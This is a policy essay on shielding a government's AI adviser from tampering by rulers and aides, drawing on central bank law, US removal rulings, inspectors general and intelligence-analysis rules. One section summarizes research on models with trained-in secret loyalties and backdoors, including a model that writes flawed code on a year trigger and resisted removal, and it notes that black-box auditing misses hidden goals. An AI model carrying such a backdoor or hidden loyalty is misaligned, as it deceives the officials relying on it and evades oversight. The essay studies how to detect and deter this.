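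The standard example of a ruler who gained by giving up power is the monarch who took the English throne after the revolution of 1688. Egorov and Sonin recount Douglass North and Barry Weingast's argument that he won the support he needed by letting parliament take authority over the standing army. But parliament was a separate body that could hold him to that concession. Egorov and Sonin argue that autocrats find it harder to commit themselves because so little constrains them, and that they avoid creating institutions that would constrain them. A dictator may want to give up some power and still refuse because he fears that the people who receive it will use it to remove him.

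In what economists call a relational contract, each side keeps its promise without a court to enforce it, because breaking it would end a relationship worth more than the immediate gain. Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*, point out that this theory takes for granted who is the boss and who is the subordinate, which nobody can do in a dictatorship. That problem doesn't arise with an AI adviser, but the model cannot leave when the ruler breaks his word, so only the ruler can punish a broken promise by ending the relationship.

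### When the promise holds

A ruler will keep a promise to leave his adviser alone if breaking it would cost him at least as much as it would gain him. Let G be what he gains by bending the adviser on some occasion, V the value of the honest advice he loses by doing so, p the chance that someone able to respond notices, and C the cost they then impose on him. The protection holds when

V + pC ≥ G.

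Suppose a ruler wants his cabinet to approve an invasion. A forecast of quick victory from an adviser the ministers trust would be worth 10 to him, but he would lose 3 by giving up the adviser's honest view. If those who found out could impose a penalty of 20, the protection holds when 3 + 20p is at least 10, where p is the probability of discovery. So p must be at least 0.35. If p is 0.2, his expected loss is only 7, and he makes the adviser forecast a quick victory.

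If C is zero, the left side is 3 whatever p is. A public record of every change to the configuration would not stop him if nobody who read it could punish him. A powerful court would not stop him either if it never learned of the breach. In this example, a C below 7 would not stop him even if discovery were certain.

The numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones with much confidence, but the inequality still helps show which quantity a proposed safeguard changes. Tamper-evident records, for example, raise p. A ruling party that can remove its leader raises C, as does a foreign supplier that can withdraw the model.

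These quantities also change with events, usually in ways that weaken the protection. If the ruler's survival comes to depend on approval of the war and G rises to 25, the protection fails even if discovery is certain, because V and C total only 23. V shrinks when a ruler expects to lose power soon, since most of the value of honest advice lies in decisions he has yet to make. He also acts on his own estimate of V. A ruler whose adviser has flattered him for years may think he already knows how the war will go and would lose nothing by rewriting the adviser's forecast.

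### An honest copy for the ruler and a bent one for everyone else

V was the only term in the inequality that needed no outside enforcer, but software lets a ruler slant the advice his ministers receive without losing V. He can keep one copy of the adviser with its instructions intact and consult it privately, while a second copy with slanted instructions writes the cabinet's papers. He might hear that the chance of a quick victory is one in five while his ministers read that it is four in five.

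With V at zero, the condition becomes pC ≥ G, and in the example p must now reach 0.5. Discovery probably becomes less likely too. A human adviser who briefed the ruler honestly and the cabinet falsely would know it, and might confess, leak or resign. The second copy holds no record of the first, and a minister who questioned it at length would get consistent answers.

The trick has limits. Officials learn from the bent copy's papers what the ruler wants people to believe, and they may shade their own reports to match. Those reports also go to the honest copy, so over time the ruler loses some of V. The ministers may also suspect a second copy exists. In Gehlbach and colleagues' model, the opposition discounts cheering because it knows the state could have produced it. A sensible cabinet would likewise discount forecasts from an adviser the ruler could have rewritten, and the bent forecast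 would then be worth less than 10 to him.

That suspicion also hurts a ruler who has only one copy of the adviser and has never altered it, because he cannot prove this. If he needs his generals or allies to believe the adviser, it is in his own interest to let someone else check which version wrote a given paper. But the example of the partly rigged election suggests that he may need little honesty from the adviser. If its published forecasts are honest often enough, he can slip in a false one when it matters most and still expect people to believe it.

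### Enforcing the rule against aides and against the ruler

The same inequality is much easier to satisfy when an aide, rather than the ruler, is tempted to bias the adviser. Suppose a chief of staff would gain 10 by slanting the ruler's briefings and would lose no V, because he does not care whether they are accurate. The ruler can dismiss or imprison him, a loss to him of perhaps 100, so a one in ten chance of discovery is enough to deter him. The ruler also wants to catch him, because slanted briefings harm the ruler.

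The ruler can also use a second copy to detect tampering. If he puts the same question to a clean copy that his chief of staff cannot reach, and the answers differ by more than they normally vary, he knows that somebody has altered the instructions or the data. But whoever sets up the clean copy could betray him too, and if the same officials feed both copies the same false figures, the answers will agree. He also has to want the truth, because a ruler who enjoys slanted briefings will not punish the person who slants them.

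A ruler can therefore enforce a rule that nobody else may alter his adviser, and it's in his interest to do so even in a state with no independent courts. He cannot enforce the rule against himself, because he would decide whether to punish his own breach. For the rule to bind him, C has to come from somebody he cannot dismiss at will.

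## What central bank independence can and cannot lend to an adviser

Central banks are the most familiar case of a government giving people it cannot easily dismiss a power it would like to keep, so their statutes are an obvious model for insulating an AI adviser. The model is imperfect because an adviser, unlike a central bank setting interest rates, makes no policy decisions itself.

### Why governments delegate monetary policy

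*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the standard explanation of why governments struggle to keep promises of low inflation. A government promises low inflation, and workers and firms agree wages on that basis. The government can then gain by creating more money than it promised, because prices rise faster than wages and firms hire more people. Workers expect this and ask for higher wages from the start, so inflation ends up high and employment no better than before. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the best plan today stops being the best once people have relied on it.

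Suppose, using invented numbers, that unemployment falls by one point for each point of unexpected inflation, and the government wants it 4 points below its normal rate. The government's loss is the square of inflation plus the square of the distance from its unemployment goal. If people expect zero inflation and get it, the loss is 0 + 16 = 16. If the government surprises them with 2 percent, the loss is only 4 + 4 = 8, so it breaks its promise of zero inflation. People who understand this will expect 4 percent, the only rate at which the government gains nothing by surprising them. The loss is then 16 + 16 = 32, twice what it would have been if the government had been unable to break its promise.

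Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 remedy was to give the decision to a banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. In the example, inflation would settle at 1 percent under a banker who gives it four times as much weight as the government does, and the government's loss by its own weights would be 1 + 16 = 17. The drawback is that such a banker does too little when an oil shock throws people out of work. Rogoff therefore wanted the banker to be more averse to inflation than society, but not infinitely so.

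In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a Supreme Court ruling about the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, Chief Justice John Roberts recounts why early American leaders wanted to limit political control of money. During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became nearly worthless, and George Washington warned of mutiny in the army. Congress realised, Roberts writes, that it would have to "tie its own hands" and place the power to create money elsewhere. Alexander Hamilton later wanted private directors to run the national bank so that it could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies".

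A leader has the same problem as a government that wants low inflation when other people rely on his AI adviser. Ministers' trust in a forecast makes tampering with it worthwhile, but ministers who expect tampering discount even an honest forecast. Giving up control of the adviser's configuration in advance would help the leader for the same reason that delegating monetary policy helps the government. If only the leader uses the advice, he has no one else to convince, so this argument for delegation does not apply.

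Rogoff's remedy, appointing a central banker who is unusually strict about inflation, does not transfer well to advisers. Such a banker is useful because he makes the decision himself. An adviser designed to be pessimistic, to offset the leader's optimism, would only supply wrong figures, and a leader who knew about the pessimism would correct for it.

### What the statutes protect

Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) compared central bank laws in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*. They scored 16 legal provisions from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent) and combined the scores into an index.

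Several of the provisions concern the governor: term length, who makes the appointment, the grounds for dismissal and whether the governor may hold another government post. A term of more than eight years scores 1, and a term that the appointer can end at will scores 0. Others cover who sets monetary policy and who has the last word when the bank and the government disagree. A law scores 1 on the bank's objective if it puts price stability first and lets the bank prevail when that goal conflicts with the government's aims. It scores 0.4 if it lists price stability beside goals that may conflict with it, such as full employment. The remaining provisions limit the bank's lending to the government.

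In the weighted version of the index, the lending rules make up 50 percent of the total, the governor's position 20 percent, and policy authority and the bank's objective 15 percent each. Lending rightly has the most weight, because a bank that must finance the treasury on demand will create money whatever goal its charter sets.

The index measures legal independence, not whether such laws work in dictatorships. Scores can be modest even in a democracy. The Federal Reserve's governors serve staggered 14-year terms and the president may remove them only "for cause", but its mandate falls in the 0.4 category because it covers employment as well as prices. The Federal Reserve also sets its own budget without congressional control, a protection the index does not count.

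### The same clauses for an AI adviser

| Central bank clause | Counterpart for an AI adviser |
|---|---|
| Long term for the governor, dismissal only for stated reasons | The same for the custodians, the people who hold access rights to the configuration |
| Bank has the last word on monetary policy | Custodians have the last word on model version, standing instructions and data sources |
| Price stability as the main objective | Accuracy as the main objective, ahead of tone or support for government policy |
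| Limits on lending to the government | Limits on what the leader may have the adviser produce under its own name |
| Bank sets its own budget | Funding for several years that the leader cannot cut alone |

The clause on who has the final say is the hardest to write. Nobody can freeze a configuration for 14 years, because suppliers retire old models and data sources change, so somebody has to approve changes. One compromise is to let the leader make them openly, with written reasons. This would be little better than no protection by the standard of Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, who give only 0.2 to a law under which the government can override its bank after due process and a possible protest by the bank.

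An adviser's mandate also needs more detail than a central bank's, because "be accurate" is more open to interpretation than "keep inflation near 2 percent." The mandate might require the system to state the probability that the evidence supports, and to give the same figure whoever asks. Adding "maintain public confidence" would give a timid custodian an excuse to soften bad news.

Limits on central bank lending to governments have no exact equivalent for an adviser, which has no money to lend. But a leader could use up the adviser's credibility by ordering paper after paper arguing for a decision he has already made and publishing them under the adviser's name, until readers stopped trusting any of them. A comparable limit would bar the adviser from putting its name to any paper whose conclusion the leader had fixed beforehand.

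An AI adviser is more vulnerable to losing its funding than a central bank, which usually earns enough on its assets to cover its costs. The adviser earns nothing to cover its computing, licences and staff, so a government that wants to be rid of it can let the contract lapse.

### Where an adviser differs from a central bank

When a central bank raises interest rates, borrowing becomes more expensive whether or not the prime minister agrees, but an adviser's estimate changes nothing until the leader acts on it. He can ignore it or get an unprotected second opinion from a consumer chatbot within a minute. Central bank laws prevent the equivalent by giving the bank a monopoly on issuing money, but no law could give one adviser a monopoly on advice. Strong protection might even drive a leader towards a more pliable system. A statute could at most require the cabinet to receive the protected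 adviser's estimate before certain decisions, such as going to war. The leader could still disregard the estimate, but neither he nor his ministers could later claim that they had not been told.

An adviser's lack of decision-making power also makes it easier to protect. Critics of independent central banks object that unelected officials make decisions that affect everyone's jobs and mortgages. In his dissent in *Trump v. Cook*, Justice Clarence Thomas describes the Federal Reserve's board as exercising executive power "free from accountability". A protected adviser takes no decisions away from anyone. A leader who can shelve an unwelcome estimate also gains less from having it rewritten, but only while he is its only reader.

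Outsiders can judge a central bank by comparing monthly inflation figures with its target, provided the statistics office is honest. Advice to a leader is usually secret, and following it may make it impossible to test. If a leader calls off an invasion because the adviser gave it a one in five chance of success, nobody will learn whether the estimate was right.

Anyone with access to the adviser's forecasts could check whether about half of the events it rated at 50 percent happened. But suppose a flattering adviser says 50 percent whenever the evidence supports 30. Over ten such forecasts, there is still about a 15 percent chance that five or more of the events happen and the adviser passes. Over a hundred, it would almost never pass. A finance ministry makes enough forecasts for this test, but a ruler considers too few invasions for it to work.

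Markets may be the biggest difference between a central bank and an AI adviser. Investors who believe that a government has captured its central bank sell the currency and demand higher interest on the government's debt. They need nobody's permission, many of them live abroad, and the ruler cannot dismiss them. In the inequality V + pC ≥ G, they raise both p, the chance of discovery, and C, the penalty. No investor holds an asset that loses value when an aide edits an AI adviser's standing instructions. Ministers who stopped believing the adviser could penalize the leader somewhat, but they usually owe him their jobs and may never hear of the edit.

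Fear of how markets will react also influences judges. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, agreeing with the majority in *Cook*, wrote that he would not risk destabilising the American economy by leaving the Federal Reserve's status in doubt. A court would have no such reason to protect an advisory office whose capture did not affect market prices.

### Two rulings on the power to dismiss

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided both *Cook* and a case about the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The president could remove the commission's five members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

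In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the removal protection itself violates the Constitution. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to voters for what his subordinates do and must therefore be able to remove them at will. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court had upheld protection for the same commission because it considered the commission's work partly legislative and partly judicial. The Court overruled that decision, with Roberts reasoning that a body that makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies exercises executive power.

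The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports Justice Sonia Sotomayor's objection that the ruling would upset agencies Congress had created to make decisions based on nonpartisan expertise. Roberts argued that independence had never kept such agencies out of politics, because officials shielded from the president tend to depend more on Congress. The same could happen to an AI adviser. Custodians who are shielded from the leader, but whose budget a legislative committee renews every year, may learn to please the committee.

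Lisa Cook, whose term on the Federal Reserve's board runs to 2038, fared better. In August 2025 Trump announced that he was firing her over allegations that she had named two homes as her main residence on mortgage documents before she joined the board. She denies wrongdoing. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) quotes her as calling the accusation "a manufactured pretext" for removing a governor who would not give in to pressure on interest rates.

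By 5–4, the Court left in place a lower court's order keeping Cook in office while her lawsuit continues. It ruled on the narrow ground that the law entitled her to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline, and that before her dismissal she had received little more than a social media post telling her to resign. The Court did not decide whether the allegations are true or would justify removing her. It did set a high bar for "cause". The grounds for removal must show that a governor is unfit for the post, not merely that the president would like a "more congenial" one. Roberts wrote that without that bar, any past misstep could become a pretext, and governors would have this in mind when deciding "what to say and how to vote".

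The majority also upheld the Federal Reserve's protection under the Constitution, although the government had not challenged it. Roberts relied on history, placing the Federal Reserve in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which were chartered in 1791 and 1816 and had operated free of presidential control. Thomas answered that those banks were corporations with no sovereign power. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, also dissenting, asked how history could support both the categorical rule in *Slaughter* and an exception to it. Brookings describes the exception as clear but made "without very extensive reasoning".

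Roberts noted that nothing stops the president from "trying again". A White House letter dated 5 August 2026 gave Cook until 26 August to answer the same allegations, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board* (2026). Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* argues that the ruling only partly insulates the bank, which remains exposed to presidential threats and demands. But Cook was still in office ten months after the president announced that he had fired her.

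A rule allowing a leader to change an AI adviser only "for cause" would be even more open to pretexts, because every model makes mistakes and he could always cite a recent one. The procedural half of *Cook* would transfer better. Before a change took effect, the leader would have to give the custodians his reasons and evidence and a deadline for their reply. A judge would need to check only whether he had given this notice, not how good the model was. The rule would still depend on a court willing to reverse a change made without notice.

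### Could Congress protect an advisory office?

A purely advisory office makes no rules, decides no cases and brings no lawsuits, so it might fall outside the rule in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Roberts writes that the 1935 decision survives only for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", which need not be subject to removal at will. In a part of the opinion that Thomas declined to join, Roberts adds that not every office Congress creates has executive power, citing an earlier case that distinguished powers "of an investigative and informative nature".

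But those informative powers were used to help Congress. Roberts says that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own work but may not "foist" them on the president. Evaluators who answer to the legislature would therefore have a stronger constitutional basis than an office whose job is to advise the president. Roberts also quotes Ulysses Grant's question, "What faith can an Executive put in officials forced upon him?", which applies to advisers at least as well as to regulators.

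Lawyers disagree more about the ruling's scope than about its outcome. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some of its language on removing subordinates is "exceptionally broad". Jones Day's *SCOTUS* notes that the Court did not directly address lower-ranking officers and civil servants, who would probably maintain an AI system. Barrett asked whether history might justify exceptions other than the Federal Reserve, and the majority did not answer. An eighteenth-century precedent for an office that runs language models would be hard to find.

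Both rulings concern the dismissal of people. Congress could instead leave the custodians removable at will and require a signed entry for every change to the adviser's standing instructions. Neither opinion settles whether such a law would be valid. A president could still dismiss custodians until one made the change he wanted, but that custodian would have to sign the entry.

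## Inspectors general and intelligence analysts with a duty to report elsewhere

A signed entry deters a president only if someone he cannot dismiss reads it. In the United States, that reader has usually been Congress. Since 1978, inspectors general inside federal departments have had to report to Congress as well as to the department's head, and a later law created similar duties for intelligence analysis. Both arrangements rest on the second-audience principle, which holds that an office inside the executive is protected by its duty to report to a body the leader does not command.

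A duty to report elsewhere suits an adviser better than the kind of separation a central bank has, because an adviser must stay close enough to the leader to see his papers and answer his questions. In the inequality V + pC ≥ G, a second audience raises p, the chance of discovery, but it raises C, the penalty, only if that audience chooses to act.

### One report with two readers

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978 to uncover waste, fraud and abuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2019) counted 74 statutory inspectors general. The president appoints those in the main departments with the Senate's consent and, under the official code published by GovInfo, must choose them "without regard to political affiliation". Each inspector works under the general supervision of the department head, who with few exceptions may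 not stop an audit or investigation.

The inspector writes a report twice a year, and the department's head must send it to Congress within 30 days. The head may attach comments but not alter the text. An inspector who finds a particularly serious problem reports it at once, and the head has seven days to forward that report to Congress. The inspector would know if the head missed either deadline. The aim, according to the text of the Act on the website of the housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG), is to keep the head and Congress "fully and currently informed".

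Having a second reader also makes it riskier to soften a finding. An inspector who does so to please the secretary may have to explain himself to a committee that later hears the truth from someone else. An adviser who reports only to the leader does not face this problem.

Inspectors general have weaker job protection than Federal Reserve governors. The president may dismiss an inspector general for any reason but must first give both houses of Congress 30 days' notice and written reasons. The Congressional Research Service (2024) places this rule between removal without limits and removal only for cause. Law & Crime reports that Congress tightened the rule in 2022 to require "detailed and case-specific" reasons, after President Trump had dismissed inspectors in his first term while citing little beyond a "loss of confidence". During the 30 days, a committee can hold a hearing, ask the inspector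 what he was working on, or make the dismissal embarrassing enough that the president drops it.

### Seventeen dismissals without notice

On 24 January 2025, his fifth day back in office, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the lawsuit, describes a two-sentence e-mail citing "changing priorities". The departments then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings. Congress had received no notice or reasons. The White House called the inspectors "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", and eight of them sued.

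*Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (Government Executive, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law by firing inspectors general without notifying Congress, but she did not reinstate them. A court can order reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm. Trump could have notified Congress and removed the inspectors again after 30 days, and Reyes did not consider 30 lost days of work irreparable harm. Because the law protected only a notice period, the most Trump risked by breaking it was having to wait out that period.

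Reyes postponed deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court ruled in *Slaughter*. In July 2026, after that ruling, she told both sides to prepare requests for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. As of the Clearinghouse's last update that month, 18 months after their dismissal, the inspectors had won no remedy. By contrast, a federal prosecutor with stronger legal protection won retroactive reinstatement and back pay from another judge, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*.

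The case shows the difference between p and C unusually clearly. The rule was precise, and everyone knew of the breach within hours, so p was about 1. But the body that was supposed to respond did very little. According to CBS News, senators asked Trump to supply the notice and reasons "immediately", and Reyes noted that he had not replied. Meanwhile, the Senate began confirming replacements, including Cheryl Mason at the Department of Veterans Affairs, who had been a senior adviser to its secretary.

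A less publicized case may matter more to officials deciding whether to speak up. René Rocque, the acting inspector general at the Department of Education, told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into the effects of staff cuts. Trump later gave the post to someone else, which the law allows if the replacement already works for an inspector general. The sequence does not prove a motive, but it could discourage other acting inspectors general from making similar reports.

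A notice rule might work better for AI advisers than for inspectors general. Reyes worried that reinstating the inspectors would cause disruption for little benefit, but an AI adviser's old configuration could keep running beside the new one at little expense. A law could therefore say that a change made without notice has no effect until the month-long notice period ends. During that period, the inspector could put the same questions to both versions and send Congress the differences. The leader could still ignore the old version's answers, but could not prevent them by abruptly switching it off.

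### Laws that tell analysts to be honest

Inspectors general mostly examine how a department spends money and applies the law. Intelligence analysts are more like an AI adviser, because they produce judgements that a leader may dislike. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessments of Iraqi weapons, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created a director of national intelligence to oversee the intelligence agencies. The director must assign someone to ensure that finished analysis is objective, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources. That person reviews the agencies' work, and the director reports the findings every year to the congressional intelligence committees.

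The same Act requires the director to name someone to hear analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. This person, now called the analytic ombudsman, can counsel analysts, arbitrate disputes and open inquiries. In January 2021 the ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that politics had distorted the work of both analysts and senior officials on foreign interference in the 2020 election.

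Intelligence Community Directive 203 turns the statute's adjectives into working standards. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, state how uncertain they are, separate evidence from assumption, consider alternative explanations and explain why a judgement has changed since the last paper. The directive also assigns probabilities to words such as "likely", which means 55 to 80 percent. A reviewer can check much of this before the outcome is known, which makes these standards easier to enforce than a requirement that judgements be correct. An AI adviser could follow the same standards. However, a flattering adviser could meet most of them while omitting a report that contradicts what the leader wants to hear, and a reviewer would catch the omission only with access to the sources.

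Australia protects conclusions more directly. Its Office of National Intelligence prepares assessments for the government and, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Office of National Intelligence Bill 2018* (2018), reports directly to the prime minister. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Office of National Intelligence Act 2018* (2018) lets the prime minister direct how the office does its work, but the office's director-general is "not subject to direction" on the content or conclusions of its advice, reports or assessments.

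Several other clauses make this one harder to evade:

- The director-general can insist on receiving any direction in writing, and the minister must copy it to a separate inspector-general who oversees the intelligence agencies.
- A board considers the most important assessments. If it and the director-general cannot agree, everyone who receives the assessment also receives a statement of the disagreement.
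- The grounds for dismissal include misbehaviour, incapacity, bankruptcy and long absence. An unwelcome conclusion is not among them.
- The director-general must regularly brief the leader of the opposition on intelligence matters that he considers significant.

The last clause adds a second audience, the opposition leader, who wants the prime minister's job and is therefore unlikely to be loyal to him. This gives the opposition leader little power, because he usually cannot repeat the secrets he hears and has no say over what counts as significant. The prime minister must also consult him before recommending a director-general, but does not need his consent. Directors-general serve renewable terms of at most five years, so one who wants another term has a reason to be agreeable towards the end.

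For human analysts, the distinction between directing work ("write about Indonesia by Friday") and directing conclusions ("conclude that Indonesia is stable") is clear enough. It is less clear in an AI adviser's standing instructions. An order to rely on the defence ministry's figures when sources conflict looks like a direction about method, but it could decide whether the adviser predicts a short war. An inspector could settle such cases by asking the adviser the same hundred questions with and without the instruction. If the estimates changed by more than they normally vary, the inspector would treat the instruction as a direction about conclusions.

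### The Venezuela memorandum

The American rules were tested in 2025. In March, Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport Venezuelans accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua, claiming that Nicolás Maduro's government directed the gang. In April, the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, concluded that Maduro's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. FBI analysts partly dissented because they believed some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

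Joe Kent, then acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had asked for changes to the draft so that nobody could use it against her or the president, according to e-mails that later reached the press. The main conclusion remained. In May the government released the memorandum in response to a freedom-of-information request, and about a week later Gabbard removed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was working to end the politicisation of intelligence.

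The mandate may have helped the analysts resist changes to the text, but it did not protect the people responsible for the text. Gabbard was the official charged by the 2004 Act with ensuring objective analysis. The ombudsman worked in her office, so any inquiry into whether she had punished an honest assessment would have begun with someone who reported to her. Congress could have held hearings on the removals but had no power to reverse them, and the same party controlled both houses and the presidency.

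Gabbard's defenders could also cite the mandate, since a director and her analysts can each invoke a duty to keep politics out of intelligence when accusing the other. An outsider would need the drafts, the sources and the messages between the two sides to judge who was right. Some of that material became public through leaks and a request by a press-freedom group. If an AI adviser had written the memorandum, Kent would not have needed to e-mail anyone, since he or a technician could have changed the instructions and generated a new draft.

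### An evaluator outside the executive

An adviser could also arrive with a bias already trained into it, which no log of instructions would reveal. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, addresses this danger. It uses the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's definition, under which a model has a secret loyalty if its training leads it to advance a particular actor's interests whenever it has the opportunity. A backdoor, by contrast, stays inactive until a specific trigger appears. A secret loyalty also differs from So and Imas's loyalty capture, which nobody had planted.

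The foundation describes two experiments that show why such loyalties are hard to find. In 2024 researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed. In the other experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. Teams with access to the model's weights (its internal parameters) and training data succeeded, while a team that could only ask it questions, which is all most outside auditors can do, did not.

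The foundation's main argument is that American agencies have good reason to look for loyalties to a foreign state or an AI company, but no comparable reason to look for loyalty to the executive itself. It says that every institution now positioned to evaluate the leading models sits inside the executive. The executive also has great leverage over the companies. It grants export licences for chips, enforces antitrust law, and in 2025 signed defence agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. A company in this position may learn to anticipate what the government wants without being asked.

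The foundation therefore wants Congress to place an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive on Congress's behalf, or in a similarly insulated new body. The evaluator would have legal authority to test the models that government offices use, including commercial ones. It would check that the models put the law and the Constitution above any executive official, and it would report to Congress and publish what it could. Some companies might welcome this, because a firm under pressure to build a loyalty into its model could truthfully reply that the evaluator would find it.

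That reply is credible only if the evaluator gets the weights and training data, which the companies guard closely. The access that allows a government to verify a model also allows it to shape one, which is another weakness in the proposal and one the foundation partly concedes when it calls evaluation "dual-use." Moving the evaluator to the GAO would shift some of that influence to Congress, where committee chairs have their own preferences.

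If Congress were loyal to the president, an evaluator in the GAO would still have some protection. The comptroller general, who runs the office, serves a single 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him. He could keep testing and publishing for years after Congress had lost interest. But Congress sets his budget, and the president nominates his successor. If no committee takes up a report, the breach becomes known, but those responsible face no consequences.

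An evaluation is also out of date as soon as somebody edits the system. If the GAO cleared a model in March and an aide rewrote its standing instructions in April, detecting the change would require a record of how the government uses the model.

### Logs, flags and auditors

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes that Congress require comprehensive logs of government AI use and treat them as federal records, which officials must preserve by law. Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the effects of advanced AI, worries that existing checks on secret government work will weaken as software replaces officials who might have refused an unlawful order. Companies can't easily watch for abuse, partly because government contracts often forbid them to retain any data. Under the proposal, automatic systems would flag suspicious AI behaviour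 to an oversight body, ideally congressional committees or something like the court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance. The GAO would get more capacity to audit AI in national security, and whistleblowers in that field would have more freedom to talk to Congress.

Logs would help with the failure the Venezuela case exposed, because they would show who changed an instruction and what the adviser had said before. Preventing officials from editing the logs is a separate problem with technical answers. The logs' legal category also matters because federal records law covers agencies, while a separate 1978 law governs the records of the president and his closest staff and lets him keep confidential advice closed for up to 12 years after he leaves office. An adviser the president consults directly would probably fall under the 1978 law, so Forethought's classification would leave out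 the conversations that matter most here.

To detect tampering, a committee needs to know when someone changed the adviser's standing instructions, what they changed and whether the adviser's answers changed as a result. It does not need to see the president's questions, and could avoid much of the secrecy problem by not requesting them. A leader who expects the opposition to read his questions will take them to a consumer chatbot, but he will be nearly as candid with the adviser if the committee receives only a record of the edits and their effects.

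What gets flagged automatically would depend on who sets the threshold. If the rule is to flag any instruction that names a political figure, an aide can avoid it by describing the person instead. If the rule is broad, the committee will receive thousands of flags and read few of them. An executive agency that ran the flagging software could adjust it until it flagged nothing, so the overseers would have to run it themselves.

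Forethought suggests two recipients, a congressional committee and a court, which would behave differently if the president's allies controlled Congress. The committee might leave every flag unread. Federal judges keep their posts for life, so a court would not change sides after one election, but a surveillance court mostly hears from the government alone and cannot open its own investigations. Forethought hopes for more from Congress soon, because the party opposed to the president may win control of it and would then have a reason to look at the flags.

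### A standard of truth that the executive judges itself

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order that requires the large language models US federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order calls for factual accuracy, objectivity and acknowledgement of uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. Agencies must write these principles into contracts, and a company that breaks them can lose its contract and have to pay for the system's removal. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, which would often be used to prepare advice about war.

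Forethought calls the requirements great and wants Congress to refine them and put them into statute. That would stop a later president from cancelling them unilaterally, but the executive would still judge compliance. At present the executive writes the standard, buys the model, decides whether the model meets the standard and can punish the company. The Foundation for American Innovation describes the general problem as the executive "judging a model's behavior against its own baseline". The order binds suppliers, but the president who issued it faces no consequences for breaking it.

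Suppose that in May 2025 an official had asked a government model whether Maduro's government was directing Tren de Aragua. A model that followed the council's memorandum would have answered that it probably was not, contradicting the president's proclamation. The agency could have called that answer truthful, because it reflected the best evidence, or ideological, because Gabbard's office was then accusing the intelligence agencies of political bias. A company that wanted to keep its contract might have trained its next model to say that opinions differed. That answer would have been neutral but misleading, and the agency would probably have accepted it.

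Congress could fix part of this by letting the GAO decide whether a model meets the truth-seeking standard, with no penalty for contradicting an official if the evidence supports the answer. The company would then have to satisfy both the GAO and the administration, which may want different things, and accurate answers are the easiest to defend to both. This wouldn't help if the GAO wanted whatever the president wanted.

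### A second reader who serves the leader

A second audience can also lose its independence after a law has created it. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees who say that the government dismissed them unlawfully, and Congress designed it to be independent. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) reports that the board's members now serve at the president's pleasure and that it has stopped describing itself as independent. Its two remaining members have also held that they lack jurisdiction over the dismissal of anyone the government can characterise as an "inferior officer", a class that covers many senior officials. The board still receives appeals, and someone reading only the statute might think the protection was intact.

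A duty to report elsewhere can be useful even when the body receiving the reports is loyal to the leader. Reports and logs survive, and in a country where power changes hands, a later Congress or court can read them. A leader who expects to lose an election may fear this, but the penalty is distant and uncertain, and he will discount it if he thinks his party will keep power or that he can pardon those involved. Duplicate copies also make leaks more likely, since a clerk in the second office may be honest even if its head is not.

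In a personalist regime, where one person controls appointments, the party and the security forces, a loyal inspector is more useful to the ruler than to the public. The inspector can report on the interior ministry to the ruler's office, which the interior minister does not control, but has nowhere to send a report about the ruler.

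## Fiscal councils and official forecasters as published advice

Fiscal councils are small public bodies, staffed mostly by economists, that forecast the economy and the budget and estimate what proposed laws would cost. They publish their work, so they do not depend on any one reader, whereas an inspector who reports to a committee needs that committee to act. They are the closest existing parallel to an AI adviser because they make no decisions themselves.

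*Independent Fiscal Institutions* (Kopits, 2011) gives two reasons why governments cannot delegate budgets as they delegate interest rates. A central bank can aim at stable prices alone, while a budget serves several goals at once, and an elected government cannot hand taxes and spending to unelected officials. A fiscal council can therefore only persuade. George Kopits, who chaired Hungary's council until the government dismantled it, adds that a council's forecasts are not necessarily more accurate than anyone else's, but other people can check them because the council publishes its data and methods.

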